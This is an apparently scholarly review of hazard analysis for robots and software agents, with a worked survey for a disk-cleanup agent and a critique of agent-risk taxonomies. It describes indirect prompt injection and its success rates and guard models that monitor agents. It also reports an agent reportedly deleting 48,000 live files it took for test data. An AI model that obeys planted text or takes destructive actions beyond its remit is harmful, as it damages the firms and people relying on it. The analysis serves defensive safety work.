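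Harper and Caleb-Solly proposed replacing this division with Zemach's four types, which depend on whether a thing is bounded in space and whether it is bounded in time. Two yes-or-no questions have exactly four combinations of answers, so the types can't overlap or leave anything out. Other planned additions included a formal treatment of regions and periods, and a catalogue of the ways material things can be put together. Harper and Caleb-Solly did not yet know whether all these parts would be consistent with one another.

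### Boundaries that exist by convention

Another planned addition was the *fiat boundary*, a term from the philosophers Barry Smith and Achille Varzi. A fiat boundary exists because an observer or a social convention establishes it, without any physical barrier. Two examples are the doorway between two rooms and the centre line of a road. A car can easily cross the centre line, but the line matters because oncoming drivers expect nobody to cross it without checking. ESHA's original categories could cover the paint on the road surface, but they don't prompt an analyst to ask about the rule it marks.

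Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, defined such a boundary in a form a computer can test. They wanted to check driverless cars against the UK Highway Code, which requires a driver to make sure the road ahead is clear enough before overtaking. A program can apply that rule only if it can detect when overtaking begins. They defined overtaking as starting when the car first enters the adjacent lane and ending when it is entirely back in its own lane after passing the other vehicle. Their database stores each lane as a polygon and each vehicle as a box, so a simple test for overlap detects both moments.

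The database can also define a region in front of the car that covers its thinking and braking distance. This region moves with the car and grows with its speed, but nothing on the road marks it. The legal boundaries also depend on the country, since behaviour that satisfies one highway code may break another.

The difference between a test database and a live one is also largely a matter of convention. The two can run on the same software and hold similar records, but one is live because a business relies on it. A survey that recorded only technical properties could miss the distinction that mattered most in the July 2026 accident.

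### Where completeness runs out

Harper and Caleb-Solly expected they could complete the foundational layer, though they called this an informal judgement and offered no proof. They expected gaps from the domain layer onwards. For example, even with a complete list of road parts, such as junctions, bends and straight sections, engineers could combine them into so many different roads that a catalogue would be extremely large and perhaps impossible to finish.

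The ontology can therefore be complete at its most abstract level, which is where completeness helps an analyst least. Knowing that every individual belongs to one of four abstract types does not help the analyst find the wet patch by the bar, because wet floors, staircases and slip roads belong to the lower layers.

They reply that an ontology at least shows where it is incomplete, so analysts can turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns" and manage them. This is partly right. Suppose a road ontology lists crossroads, T-junctions and roundabouts as types of junction, and its builders mark the list as unfinished. An engineer can see the gap and make the car slow down at any junction it can't classify. The mark is more useful than ESHA's "other features" because it applies to a particular branch and suggests a particular precaution.

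But the method only finds gaps within the scheme, not errors in the scheme itself. If the builders had wrongly declared that the three types covered all junctions, slip roads would be missing and nothing would mark the omission. A missing property is even harder to notice. An ontology that records the shape and position of every obstacle, but not whether it is transparent, can represent every full-height window but provides no basis for flagging any of them.

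A developer who has written down that the list of junctions is unfinished can also hardly claim later that an unlisted junction was unforeseeable. The developer would have to show that finishing the list, or keeping the car away from unfamiliar junctions, would have been grossly disproportionate. That requirement seems reasonable, but it makes the ontology less useful as a legal defence than its inventors may have hoped.

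### What happened after 2021

Harper and Caleb-Solly planned to build domain and application ontologies for care robots and driverless vehicles, publish a journal paper on each stage, and collect the work in a handbook. They also planned to derive test scenarios from a survey of a driverless vehicle's route, and to judge how complete those scenarios were with a measure called situation coverage.

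Work on the formal ontology appears to have stalled. In September 2022, Caleb-Solly was still presenting the 2021 proposal, with no newer ontology. Two months later, Harper's *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) listed the original guide words and described the laboratory's current research as testing robots in simulated copies of real places. Neither set of slides includes a finished ontology or a handbook. However, UWE Bristol's undated staff profile, *Dr Chris Harper*, lists further development of ESHA among his work since 2019.

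The informal method remained in use. According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, a project team combined ESHA with workshops for care providers to write safety requirements for robots that physically assist people. The team's test system was CHIRON, a ceiling-mounted prototype that helps frail older adults. Harper also recommended ESHA or an equivalent over older methods for construction robots.

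Other researchers have built ontologies with narrower aims. In *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, Adach, Ali and colleagues started from the structure of a hazard, without first trying to classify everything in the world. They applied a formal model of hazards to an automated quarry, where machines that work together can create dangers that a study of each machine alone would miss.

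### An ontology for a car that parks itself

Vehicle engineers face a more limited version of the problem because they can state the conditions in which a car is meant to drive, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might exclude snow, darkness or motorways. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents an ODD for automated valet parking as an ontology. The driver leaves the car at a handover point, and the car drives itself to a free space. It must never hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

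They began with the car's abilities and asked what each one depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the light, the angle of the sun and the layout of the road. They then took a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and traced the events that lead to it and follow from it. Fog can prevent detection, and a wet surface can affect the braking that follows. They also gave each condition measurable limits; rain, for example, counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

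They wrote the result in *description logic*, a family of formal languages for stating how classes and their members are related. A program called a *reasoner* can work out what follows from the statements and report any contradictions. One pair of statements concerns triggers:

⊤ ⊑ ∀trigger.HazardousEvent

∃trigger.⊤ ⊑ OccurrenceEvent

In the ontology, if one thing triggers another, the first is an occurrence event (an event that leads to a hazard) and the second is a hazardous event. If an engineer records that "pedestrian hidden by fog" triggers "pedestrian not detected", the reasoner can classify both events from that statement alone. Other statements link events to weather conditions, and hazards to claims in the car's safety case, so the engineer can also ask which safety claims need review if the fog limit changes. Tracing this by hand through worksheets would be slow and error-prone.

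The reasoner is much worse at catching false entries. If the engineer records that "brake failure" triggers "fog", it infers that fog is a hazardous event. It would report a contradiction only if the ontology also declared weather conditions and events disjoint, meaning that nothing can be both, and none of the published axioms does this. This is a practical reason for the disjoint types that Harper and Caleb-Solly wanted.

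The ontology's axioms also don't catch omissions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance write that two of them ensure that each class of condition has an attribute, such as heavy rain for the class "rain". But these axioms require only that anything with an attribute is a class of condition, and that whatever it has is an attribute, so a class with no attributes breaks neither. Even a stronger axiom would not expose the gap. Description logic treats unrecorded facts as unknown, not false, so the reasoner would infer that the class has some attribute nobody has named. To find the gap, an engineer has to run a separate database query for classes with no recorded attribute. The software Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used supports such queries, which are probably the most practical way to get the list of known gaps that the Bristol researchers had in mind.

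The numerical limits are largely outside the logic. The ontology stores "≥ 0.77" as a named item, so the reasoner can't infer that 0.9 centimetres of rain an hour is heavy, and other software has to make the comparison. Some description logics can handle numbers, so a more detailed ontology could fix this.

The fix would be worth making because two of the published rules conflict. The researchers learned these rules from simulated drives to set more precise limits. Under certain conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Under the same conditions, the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. In those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day is both inside and outside the ODD. A reasoner able to process the numbers could detect this conflict.

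It could not detect that another pair of rules appear to be reversed. At more than 56.64 km/h in very heavy rain, they put the car inside the ODD if the fog value is 2,615 or less, and outside it if the value is higher. Elsewhere in the work, the fog value is visibility in metres. If it means the same here, the car may drive in thick fog but not in clearer air. The rules don't contradict each other, so noticing the problem requires knowing that fog makes driving harder.

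Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their system in a driving simulator, but they did not test whether the ontology helped anyone find hazards. Their procedure also starts from the car's abilities and from hazards already identified, whereas ESHA starts from the surroundings. It has no obvious step for considering a condition that affects no listed hazard. Their software partly makes up for this by having analysts select the conditions that affect each event from a standard list, which includes winds from a gentle breeze to a hurricane. The list serves as a set of guide words, and analysts could also use it on paper.

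## Describing the environment of a software agent

Dogramadzi and colleagues sorted a robot's surroundings by terrain, shape, motion and purpose. Only purpose obviously applies to software. A company's file server has no terrain such as staircases or wet floors, and its files have no physical shape to collide with. A hazard survey of a server therefore needs replacements for the other three categories.

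The reasoning behind the ESHA categories applies to software agents better than the categories themselves do. Harper and Caleb-Solly note that this reasoning starts from the system's boundary. For a software agent, that boundary is the set of things the agent can read, write and call.

### Where the agent's reach ends

Etzioni and Weld described a software agent in this way in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994). Their agent worked through the web and a Unix shell, a program that runs typed commands. Its sensors were internet look-up services such as archie and gopher, and its effectors included mail, file transfer and commands for changing files. Current agents have similar parts. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), an agent's tools may be command lines, other agents, or APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests.

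Some agents have only the tools for one job. An airline's customer support agent might only be able to look up tickets and issue refunds, so its list of tools describes nearly everything it can access or change. A command line is also listed as one tool, but an agent that has one can do almost anything its account can do, so the analyst has to examine the account.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the symbol K_g for this wider set, which contains every action that agent g is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and execution environment. The actions the agent is authorized to take form a smaller set inside K_g. Instructions in a prompt may steer the agent, but they don't enforce that limit. A developer who writes "change only the test copy" has narrowed the agent's assigned role but hasn't changed K_g. A survey should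 cover K_g because the real project files in the junction accident were outside the agent's instructions but within its reach.

K_g can also grow during a task. If an agent opens a settings file and finds the password for the billing database, that database is now in its environment. The surveyor can anticipate this by listing everything the agent can read, searching it for credentials, adding whatever those credentials open, and repeating until nothing new turns up. This process will end on a closed company network but may not on the open internet.

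A list of what a software agent can read, write to and call leaves out parts of the environment that can affect the agent without its knowledge. For example, an administrator might cancel the agent's login halfway through a job, leaving a folder only partly moved. The person describing the environment has to ask separately who can stop or change the agent.

### Properties, operations and rules

The best-known description of an agent's environment comes from a textbook. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, ask five questions about it:

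- *Accessible*: can the agent sense everything relevant to its choice of action?
- *Deterministic*: do the current state and the agent's action completely determine what happens next?
- *Episodic*: is each round of sensing and acting independent of earlier ones?
- *Static*: does the environment stay the same while the agent is deliberating?
- *Discrete*: is there a limited number of distinct things to sense and do?

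They apply these questions to both software and physical machines because they think an environment's complexity matters more than whether it is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt has a fairly simple environment, while a program flying a simulated 747 has a very detailed one.

In Russell and Norvig's terms, a shared server is discrete but not accessible, deterministic, episodic or static. Some folders are closed to the agent, other people save files while it is deliberating, and a deletion on Monday can ruin a job on Friday. Russell and Norvig classify the environment of an interactive English tutor, which prints exercises for students, in the same way. The properties were meant to show how hard an agent is to design, and they do that well, but an analyst can't use them to identify which of these two programs could wipe the company's accounts.

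Developers who build practice environments for agents use a more concrete description. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat every tool call as an operation that either looks something up in an underlying database (a "read") or changes it (a "write"). They collected more than 30,000 APIs, linked those with similar parameters, and clustered them into over 1,000 domains, each with its own database structure.

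Distinguishing reads from writes is a good first step in a hazard survey, but the label "write" covers both adding a line to a log and deleting the log. Reads can also be dangerous, for example if the agent reads a password. Separate databases are convenient for training, but they leave out the possibility that a command meant for one system will damage another.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, add rules. They define an environment as a triple:

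e = ⟨E, R, T⟩

A software agent's environment can be described as a triple (E, R, T), where E contains the entities and their current state, R contains the rules for how the state can change, and T contains the tools. On a file server, E would include each file with its owner, size and date. R might include the rule that any member of staff can delete files in a project folder, and T might include commands to list, read and delete. To fill in the triple, the analyst has to write down what the system permits, which is often more than its owners intended.

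A fourth description sorts the parts of the environment by how they respond. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, borrows three types from the software engineer Michael Jackson. *Causal* domains, such as sensors and internal APIs, react predictably to commands. *Biddable* domains, mainly people, can refuse them. *Lexical* domains are stored information, such as manuals and logs. Park recommends checking that a command to a causal domain had its effect, waiting for a person to confirm in a biddable domain, and retrieving the right document from a lexical domain.

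The first precaution is particularly useful because a tool can report success even though the intended change never happened. But the lexical category fits a file server badly. Park treats stored information as a source of knowledge, not as something the agent controls, whereas an agent that clears disk space is meant to delete stored information.

Jackson's theory also shows where an environmental survey belongs in an argument for safety. Park writes the argument as:

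S, K ⊢ R

The specification S, which sets out what the machine does, and the domain knowledge K together imply the requirement R (not the same R as the rules in the triple). Suppose R is "the disk has free space and nobody loses a file they need", and S is "delete files that nobody has changed for a year". S and K imply R only if K includes "nobody needs a file that has gone unchanged for a year". The survey is meant to check K, because if a billing program still reads a price list unchanged since 2019, K is false and the agent can break the requirement while following its specification perfectly.

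### Operating domains and authorisation profiles

Other descriptions set out where an agent may work. Several proposals extend the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to language-model agents.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define the ODD as a certified subset of all the states of the world that the agent could reach. They describe it along five dimensions:

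- *Physical*: geometry, obstacles and how things move.
- *Perceptual*: which sensors work and what they can detect.
- *Contextual*: time of day, occupancy and access restrictions.
- *Governance*: who can authorise what, and which policies apply where.
- *Social or normative*: restricted roles and privacy.

The first three come from existing work on ODDs, and the last two are additions for agents that work inside institutions. Before an agent acts, a separate layer estimates the state of the world and determines whether that state is inside the ODD. If it is, the layer sets an *autonomy envelope*, (L, Π, H), where L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how far the agent may go before a checkpoint.

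The running example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms, so it is clear what belongs in the physical and perceptual dimensions. For an agent on a server, these might cover the layout of the disks and the folders the agent can see, but someone still has to work out the equivalents. The autonomy envelope applies to software agents unchanged and is probably more useful for them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an operational design domain (ODD) by the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Its preliminary list has 52 candidate use cases across nine lines of business. An agent should recognise when a request or resource is outside the domain it was assessed for, then halt, refuse or escalate. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more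 money.

Keeping an agent within its operational design domain (ODD) depends on the agent recognising where it is. In the July 2026 accident, the model treated a live database as a test one. An ODD limited to test databases would not have prevented this if the same model had to decide whether the database was live. The check should sit outside the agent and use evidence the agent can't misread, such as a login that works only on the test system.

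The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a form for recording such limits, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An organisation fills in one form for each use of an agent. The form has seven sections: identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The operating context section covers the workflow, users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions. It also records which of three tiers the agent belongs to, depending on whether it works inside one organisation, with other organisations on a shared platform, or across platforms that no single authority controls.

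The section on authority sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and includes a register of actions with serious consequences. The register records whether each action is reversible, who must approve it, and how to escalate a problem. It resembles an ESHA worksheet but starts from the agent's actions. "Delete a file" would get one entry with one answer about reversibility, although some files on the server are easy to restore and others cannot be recovered.

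The World Economic Forum counts the operating context as complete when the workflow, systems, data and jurisdictions are documented and the deployment owner has accepted them. This makes someone accountable but doesn't require anyone to check what the systems contain. A profile could correctly list "shared file server, internal documents, one jurisdiction" and still omit a link to a client's live data. The organisation needs a profile to set the limits and a survey to find out what is inside them.

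### What does not carry over from rooms

A robot waiter can harm only the people and things it can physically reach, so a hazard survey can leave out the café across town. A software agent can delete a file on a disk in another country as easily as one in the next room, provided its account has access. For a hazard survey of software, two systems are therefore close together if the same credential opens both. A web shop and a payroll database that share an administrator's password are close even if different companies host them. The surveyor has to trace which systems each credential opens.

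Deletion is also fast. If Claude Code did delete 48,000 files in 103 seconds, as the press reported, it removed about 466 files a second, and a supervisor who noticed after five seconds would already have lost more than 2,000. A robot's protective stop can work because a heavy arm takes time to cross a room, but a software safeguard has to act before the command runs, for example by limiting how many files one command can delete.

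Software agents can copy data quickly, which makes some harms harder to undo and others easier. Once a copy of a confidential file has left a company, nobody can reliably recall it, because nobody knows how many further copies exist. But an agent can also duplicate a database before changing it, which a robot can't do with a vase it is about to pick up. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, thought that most actions in software were reversible, and gave the example of compressing a file, which the agent can undo by uncompressing it. They also noted that designers can make an environment easier to tidy by adding reversible commands. That is still good advice, but reversibility then depends on what someone has built. For example, many file managers have a recycle bin, but the standard Unix delete command has none.

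The largest difference is that text can act as an instruction. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a document as text, and may obey a sentence in the document as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. To find places where it could happen, Mou and colleagues searched for fields that hold free text, that some tool can write to, and that some tool can read. The body of an email qualifies, but a date field does not. They used a language model to trace which tools read and write each field, and kept the fields that an agent would read during an ordinary task.

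Of the 191 simulated environments that passed quality checks, 88 had usable points for planting instructions. Instructions were then planted in 28 of these environments, where agents were given 87 tasks to complete. The attack succeeded in about 1% to 59% of cases with GPT-5 and about 4% to 63% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how the instruction was phrased. Both models have successors, so the rates may be out of date, but the wide ranges suggest that a test with only one phrasing could be very misleading.

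A surveyor can use the search method with one correction. Mou and colleagues assume the attacker has the same tools as the agent, so they count a field as writable if any tool can change it. On a real server, the surveyor also has to check who can use that tool, because a notes field that only the finance director can edit is a much smaller concern than a public upload page.

Finally, most boundaries in software are permissions, which are much easier to change than a wall in a care home. An administrator can open a folder to every member of staff with one command, and any colleague can create a link that leads out of it. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to treat a wider scope, new tools or more authority as a controlled change, with fresh evidence and an updated profile. That covers changes to the agent, but a colleague who creates a link hasn't changed the agent and has probably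 never heard of its profile. Some limits are firmer; for example, an agent can't erase a tape that is sitting on a shelf.

### A survey for an agent that frees disk space

Weld and Etzioni imagined a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but it deletes irreplaceable documents without first backing them up to tape. To prevent this, they proposed a constraint that the agent must respect even when it conflicts with a direct order:

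dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The part in brackets means that f is on tape or is still a file. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the agent's jth action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, for every f and every j:

if W₀ ⊨ C(f), then Wⱼ ⊨ C(f)

If the condition holds for a file at the start, it must still hold after every step. An agent considering deleting a document that isn't on tape must either copy it to tape first or look for another way to free space. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to put things back by the end, for instance by recompressing files it had to open, unless this conflicts with the user's order.

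This is an elegant solution to the problem as they set it up, but they assumed that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of W₀, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. They said the most important assumptions to relax were a static world and complete information. A survey addresses the assumption of complete information by finding out what W₀ contains.

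Suppose a design firm has a Linux server with a 10-terabyte shared disk that is 96% full. The firm gives an agent a command line and a staff account, and tells it to bring the disk below 90% by removing unneeded files from an old project folder, which means freeing more than 600 gigabytes. The survey below divides the server into background conditions, passive items, active parties and "other". Both the server and the scheme are illustrations made up for this reference, and nobody has tested the scheme. The hazards were chosen before the categories, so their good fit is no evidence that the categories would work on a real server.

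| Class | Question | Found on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions | What can the agent's account change? | Every project folder, not just the old one |
| | How is the storage arranged? | One full disk, and a second disk for current client work |
| | What rules apply? | The firm must keep its invoices for seven years |
| | What can anyone restore? | Files on the weekly tape; the delete command has no recycle bin |
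| Passive items | Where does this lead? | A link called "old-renders" |
| | Is this a copy, and why does it exist? | "ledger-copy.db" |
| | Does this open anything else? | A script containing the web shop's password |
| | Who wrote this? | A text file from a supplier |
| Active parties | Who works here? | 40 staff, some of whom save files at night |
| | What runs by itself? | A monthly billing job; a program that repeats deletions on staff laptops |
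| | Who can send things in? | Suppliers, through an upload page |
| Other | What is still unexplained? | An 80-gigabyte encrypted file with no known owner |

Background conditions replace terrain. They apply to all or much of the server and determine what any command can do there. Passive items are distinct but start nothing by themselves. The surveyor asks where each item leads, what depends on it and whether anyone can restore it, rather than what shape it has. Active parties start things, so this category includes purposeful agents and some of what ESHA counted as motion.

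Anything with its own identity either starts activity or doesn't, so items don't logically need an "other" category. The category is for things the surveyor can't identify. The firm should set a fixed rule that the agent leaves anything in this category alone and reports it to a person.

Four of the entries would produce these worksheet rows, with ESHA's columns and the failure guide words from the Bristol workshop:

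| Object | Interaction details | Failure type | Failure details | Consequence | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to live client files | The agent measures everything in the folder | Too much interaction | It empties the link as if it were a subfolder | The client's files disappear, and the full disk gains no space | An account that can change only the old project folder; a check of each file's real location |
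| Backup of the accounts | The agent compares files to find duplicates | Too much interaction | It deletes the backup as a duplicate | Nobody notices until the original fails | Backups in a place the agent can't change; a record of what each one protects |
| Billing job | The job reads files in the old folder | Failure to interact | The agent doesn't check the schedule and deletes a price list | The next invoices are late or wrong | A list of the files each job uses; no cleaning while a job is running |
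| Supplier's text file | The agent opens files to see whether anyone needs them | Too much interaction | It obeys a sentence in the file | It deletes other projects or sends files out | Decisions based on size, date and owner; no outgoing connections; a limit on deletions |

A symbolic link is a file that contains the location of another file or folder. An ordinary command to delete the link removes only the link, but a command to delete everything inside it follows the link and removes the client's files. The link is also likely to attract the agent's attention. If the agent measures folder sizes with a tool that follows links, 400 gigabytes of client work will appear to be inside the old folder, probably at the top of the list of things to delete. Restricting the account is the best safeguard because it works even if the agent and the surveyor both miss the link.

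A fresh backup often has the same contents as the original, so comparing files more accurately won't reveal which duplicates matter. "ledger-copy.db" is a backup because of the reason someone made it, and that reason may not be recorded anywhere on the disk. If the surveyor learns the reason, the firm can write a constraint in Weld and Etzioni's form, dont-disturb(exists(ledger) ∨ exists(ledger-copy)). Because the test applies after every action, the agent could delete either file but not both. That may still be too permissive, since the firm presumably made the backup because it wanted two copies.

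A scheduled billing job reads a price list that nobody has changed since 2019, so an agent that looks for old files will select the list. The time when a program last read the file would be better evidence of whether it is still in use, but some servers don't record that time. The agent's account may also not be allowed to see other users' scheduled jobs, so the surveyor has to ask an administrator about them.

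A job that is running during the cleanup causes a different problem. On Linux, if the agent deletes a file that a program still has open, the system doesn't free the space until the program closes the file. The delete command succeeds, but the disk remains 96% full, and the agent may delete more files to reach its target. Park warns about this mistake of taking a successful command as proof that the world has changed. The agent should measure free space after each batch and stop if it hasn't changed.

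A file uploaded by a supplier belongs under passive items, but the supplier who wrote it is an active party, and the surveyor needs both entries to see the danger. The file meets the test Mou and colleagues use, because an outsider can write free text through the upload page and the agent can read it through its command line. The simplest precaution is for the agent not to open documents, since it can learn a lot from their size, date and owner. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because file names are also text that the supplier chooses.

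As a further safeguard for all four rows, the agent could move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. The holding area has to be on another disk, because moving files within the full disk frees no space. The billing job would still fail, but someone could put the price list back within minutes. A holding area can't help with files the agent has already sent outside the company.

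The rows contain enough for the firm to fill in the autonomy envelope that Bensalem and colleagues propose, but they don't include probabilities, which require evidence that a survey doesn't collect. L could be "the agent proposes and a person approves". Π could be listing, measuring and moving files, with no permanent deletion and no network access. H could be 100 files or 50 gigabytes, whichever comes first. At 50 gigabytes a batch, the job would take at least 13 approvals, which seems reasonable for clearing 600 gigabytes from a disk that 40 people use.

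The firm should also repeat part of the survey while the agent is working. A program can look for links and check the real location of every file immediately before each move, with almost no overhead. Finding out why someone made a backup means asking that person, and the firm won't want to do that before every batch, so it could instead have the agent leave alone any file that has appeared since the last full survey.

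## Taxonomies for computers, tools and the web

The disk survey used categories invented for a single example. A firm might prefer an established list, and since 2025 researchers and security groups have published several for agents that use computers, tools and websites. Most were designed for training or testing models, not for inspecting a server. Before using one, the firm should therefore check what the list classifies, what rule divides its categories, whether they overlap, and what evidence supports them.

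The most important difference between taxonomies is what they classify. A taxonomy can classify places (such as an upload folder), causes (a forged email), behaviour (deleting without asking) or harms (lost money). All four kinds are useful in a risk assessment, but only a list of places shows a surveyor where to look for hazards.

### Sorting risks by where they start

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covers computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. It divides the risks into those that come from the environment and those that come from the user. Its 492 tasks test how agents handle these risks on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.

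| Source of risk | Category | Tasks | Agent intended the risky act | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Phishing websites | 56 | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| | Phishing emails | 32 | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| | Pop-ups and advertisements | 50 | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| | Misleading text on the screen | 50 | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| | Forged login pages | 33 | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| | CAPTCHAs | 33 | 74.6% | 37.5% |
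| User | Web | 42 | 95.7% | 86.6% |
| | Code | 41 | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| | Operating system | 30 | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| | Social media | 30 | 87.7% | 21.5% |
| | Multimedia | 50 | 87.2% | 50.4% |
| | Office software | 22 | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| | Files | 23 | 41.1% | 33.3% |

A language model measured intention by reading the agent's reasoning and actions and looking for any step that aimed at the risky result. A program measured completion by checking whether the result had happened, for instance whether the agent had clicked the advertisement. A run was classed as unsafe if it contained at least one unsafe step.

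On average, the agents completed 60.29% of the risks from the environment and 59.07% of those from users. The rates vary much more between categories within each group, so the source of a risk is a poor predictor of how these agents would handle it.

The rates describe ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which have successors. The study's design also raised the rates. Yang and colleagues ran the tasks several times, mostly kept those that often triggered the risk, and made some risks easier to trigger because the agents were not very capable. The results show that agents could fail in these ways, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

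*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 of the 13 categories with six agents, some built on newer models. Without added defences, the agents were unsafe in 47% to 67% of runs. Zhang and colleagues left out phishing websites because agents often started on a copy of a real site, and only the address showed that it was fake. Yang and colleagues had noted that agents ignored the browser's "Not secure" notice, so the address was not the only clue. But an agent that starts on the fake page hasn't been lured there, which makes the 99.2% in the table hard to interpret.

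Yang and colleagues also don't use the same rule to divide all their categories. They sort environmental risks by the kind of lure but user risks by application, so a firm can't look up which lures appear in office software.

This causes a more serious problem for a surveyor, because the user half includes some dangers that are in the surroundings. Suppose someone tells an agent to upload a software project to a public site, and the project contains a password. Yang and colleagues treat this as a risk from the user, who relied too heavily on the agent. But the password is in a file, where a survey could find it, and the environmental categories alone would not prompt a surveyor to look for it.

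CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, are the only environmental category that clearly involves no deception. The website's owner put the puzzle there for a good reason, and the agent does wrong by solving it without permission. Advertisements are a borderline case. Agents often set off pop-ups they are trying to close because they miss the small "X" and click something next to it. This hazard comes from the screen layout and would exist even if every advertisement were honest.

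*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent itself as a third origin and uses the three origins to generate training examples for a guard model, a second model that monitors an agent's steps and can block them. Its seven agent categories cover mistakes such as acting on an incorrect assumption, failing to ask for clarification, and turning a draft into a real action. The six environmental categories are prompt injection, goal hijack, tool-use steering, data exfiltration (sending private data out), memory poisoning and resource exhaustion. All six describe content that somebody planted, and they overlap heavily. For example, a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger would fit at least the first four.

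The paper opens with an example that involves no attacker. An agent has set up a graphics program that works with one version of a graphics driver, the software that lets programs use the graphics card. Later, to train a model, the agent plans to install a newer driver that would break the graphics program. Xiong and colleagues classify risks by where the harm first emerges. This case belongs under the agent because their category of planning failures includes overlooked dependencies.

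That is a fair answer to who made the mistake. But a surveyor needs to know that two programs depend on one driver, and would find no environmental category under which to record it. If a hazard is a combination of things, as Zhou and colleagues argue, any rule that assigns it to a single origin will leave out part of it.

The evidence for the three origins is also thin. Xiong and colleagues simulated 75,180 training examples. One model acted as the agent, another generated the tool outputs, and GPT-5.5 labelled the results. Because the taxonomy determined what the models generated, the examples can't show whether it covers the ways real agents fail.

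The tests of the guard model suggest that dangers without an attacker may deserve more coverage. Without a guard, the test agent obeyed planted instructions in 16.6% of cases on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. It failed in 84.2% of cases on LPS-Bench, where risks tend to come from the delayed consequences of a long plan. The gap is only suggestive because LPS-Bench includes some hostile scenarios and the two benchmarks probably differ in difficulty.

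### Separating causes, behaviour and harm

Many lists of agent risks put prompt injection next to unauthorised access, as if they were the same sort of thing. *Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises this habit and proposes three separate axes:

- *Risk source*: where the danger comes from, in eight categories covering the user, the environment, tools and the agent itself.
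- *Failure mode*: what the agent does wrong, in 11 categories such as flawed planning or acting without confirmation.
- *Real-world harm*: what damage results, in ten categories such as financial loss or loss of privacy.

An analyst chooses a category from each axis. For the July 2026 accident, where a model mistook a live database for a test one, an analyst would probably choose a failure inside the agent (source), flawed reasoning (failure mode) and damage to a system (harm). The three axes allow 880 combinations from only 29 categories and let an analyst record that one cause led to several harms.

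The separation is hard to maintain. The paper's introduction classes unauthorised access as a harm, while the section on the taxonomy classes it as a kind of behaviour. The axes also aren't fully independent, since the failure mode "unauthorized information disclosure" nearly always causes a privacy harm. Categories on the same axis can overlap too. If an agent uses a browsing tool to fetch a page with hidden instructions, the source could be "indirect prompt injection" or "corrupted tool feedback".

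Of the eight sources, "Unreliable or misinformation" is particularly useful here. It covers incorrect, outdated or incomplete information that the agent finds in its environment, explicitly including cases where nobody meant harm. An old manual that gives the wrong folder would fit. But the category is limited to bad information. The price list in the disk survey was accurate, and the danger was that a billing program still needed it. An analyst would have to classify that danger as one of the agent's own failures.

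The researchers built a benchmark around the taxonomy and tested how well models could label recorded runs with the right source, failure mode and harm. This shows whether the labels are usable but not whether the taxonomy is complete, because a danger with no label can't lower a model's score.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to combining places with harms. They mapped eight types of risk against 34 applications in which they might occur. The risks are hate and harassment, disinformation, illegal content, fraud, loss of privacy, malware, unstable systems, and unsafe automation. The applications fall into six domains, such as system tools, office software and communication. On their map, hate speech is concentrated in social applications, and threats to system stability in system tools and programming software. Privacy risks are spread widely, with peaks in web and communication software.

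A map like this would be helpful if it came from accidents, but Zhang and colleagues made it with a language model. They gave the model the name of each application and asked for typical uses, then for four to eight safety rules for each use, and finally for tasks that might lead an agent to break a rule. They then counted the risks in the resulting 1,288 tasks. The map mainly shows which risks the model associates with which applications, although the researchers regard its sensible pattern as a sign that it reflects real threats. They had also told the model to write at least four rules about harmful content whenever a use involved generating content, which would have increased the counts for that risk.

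The instructions for creating tasks exclude most ordinary accidents. The user must request or imply the risky action, or something deceptive on the screen must prompt it. Evidence of the risk must also be visible in the request or on the screen. The directory junction that led Claude Code to the real project files would probably fail both conditions, so an empty cell on the map is not evidence that the place is safe.

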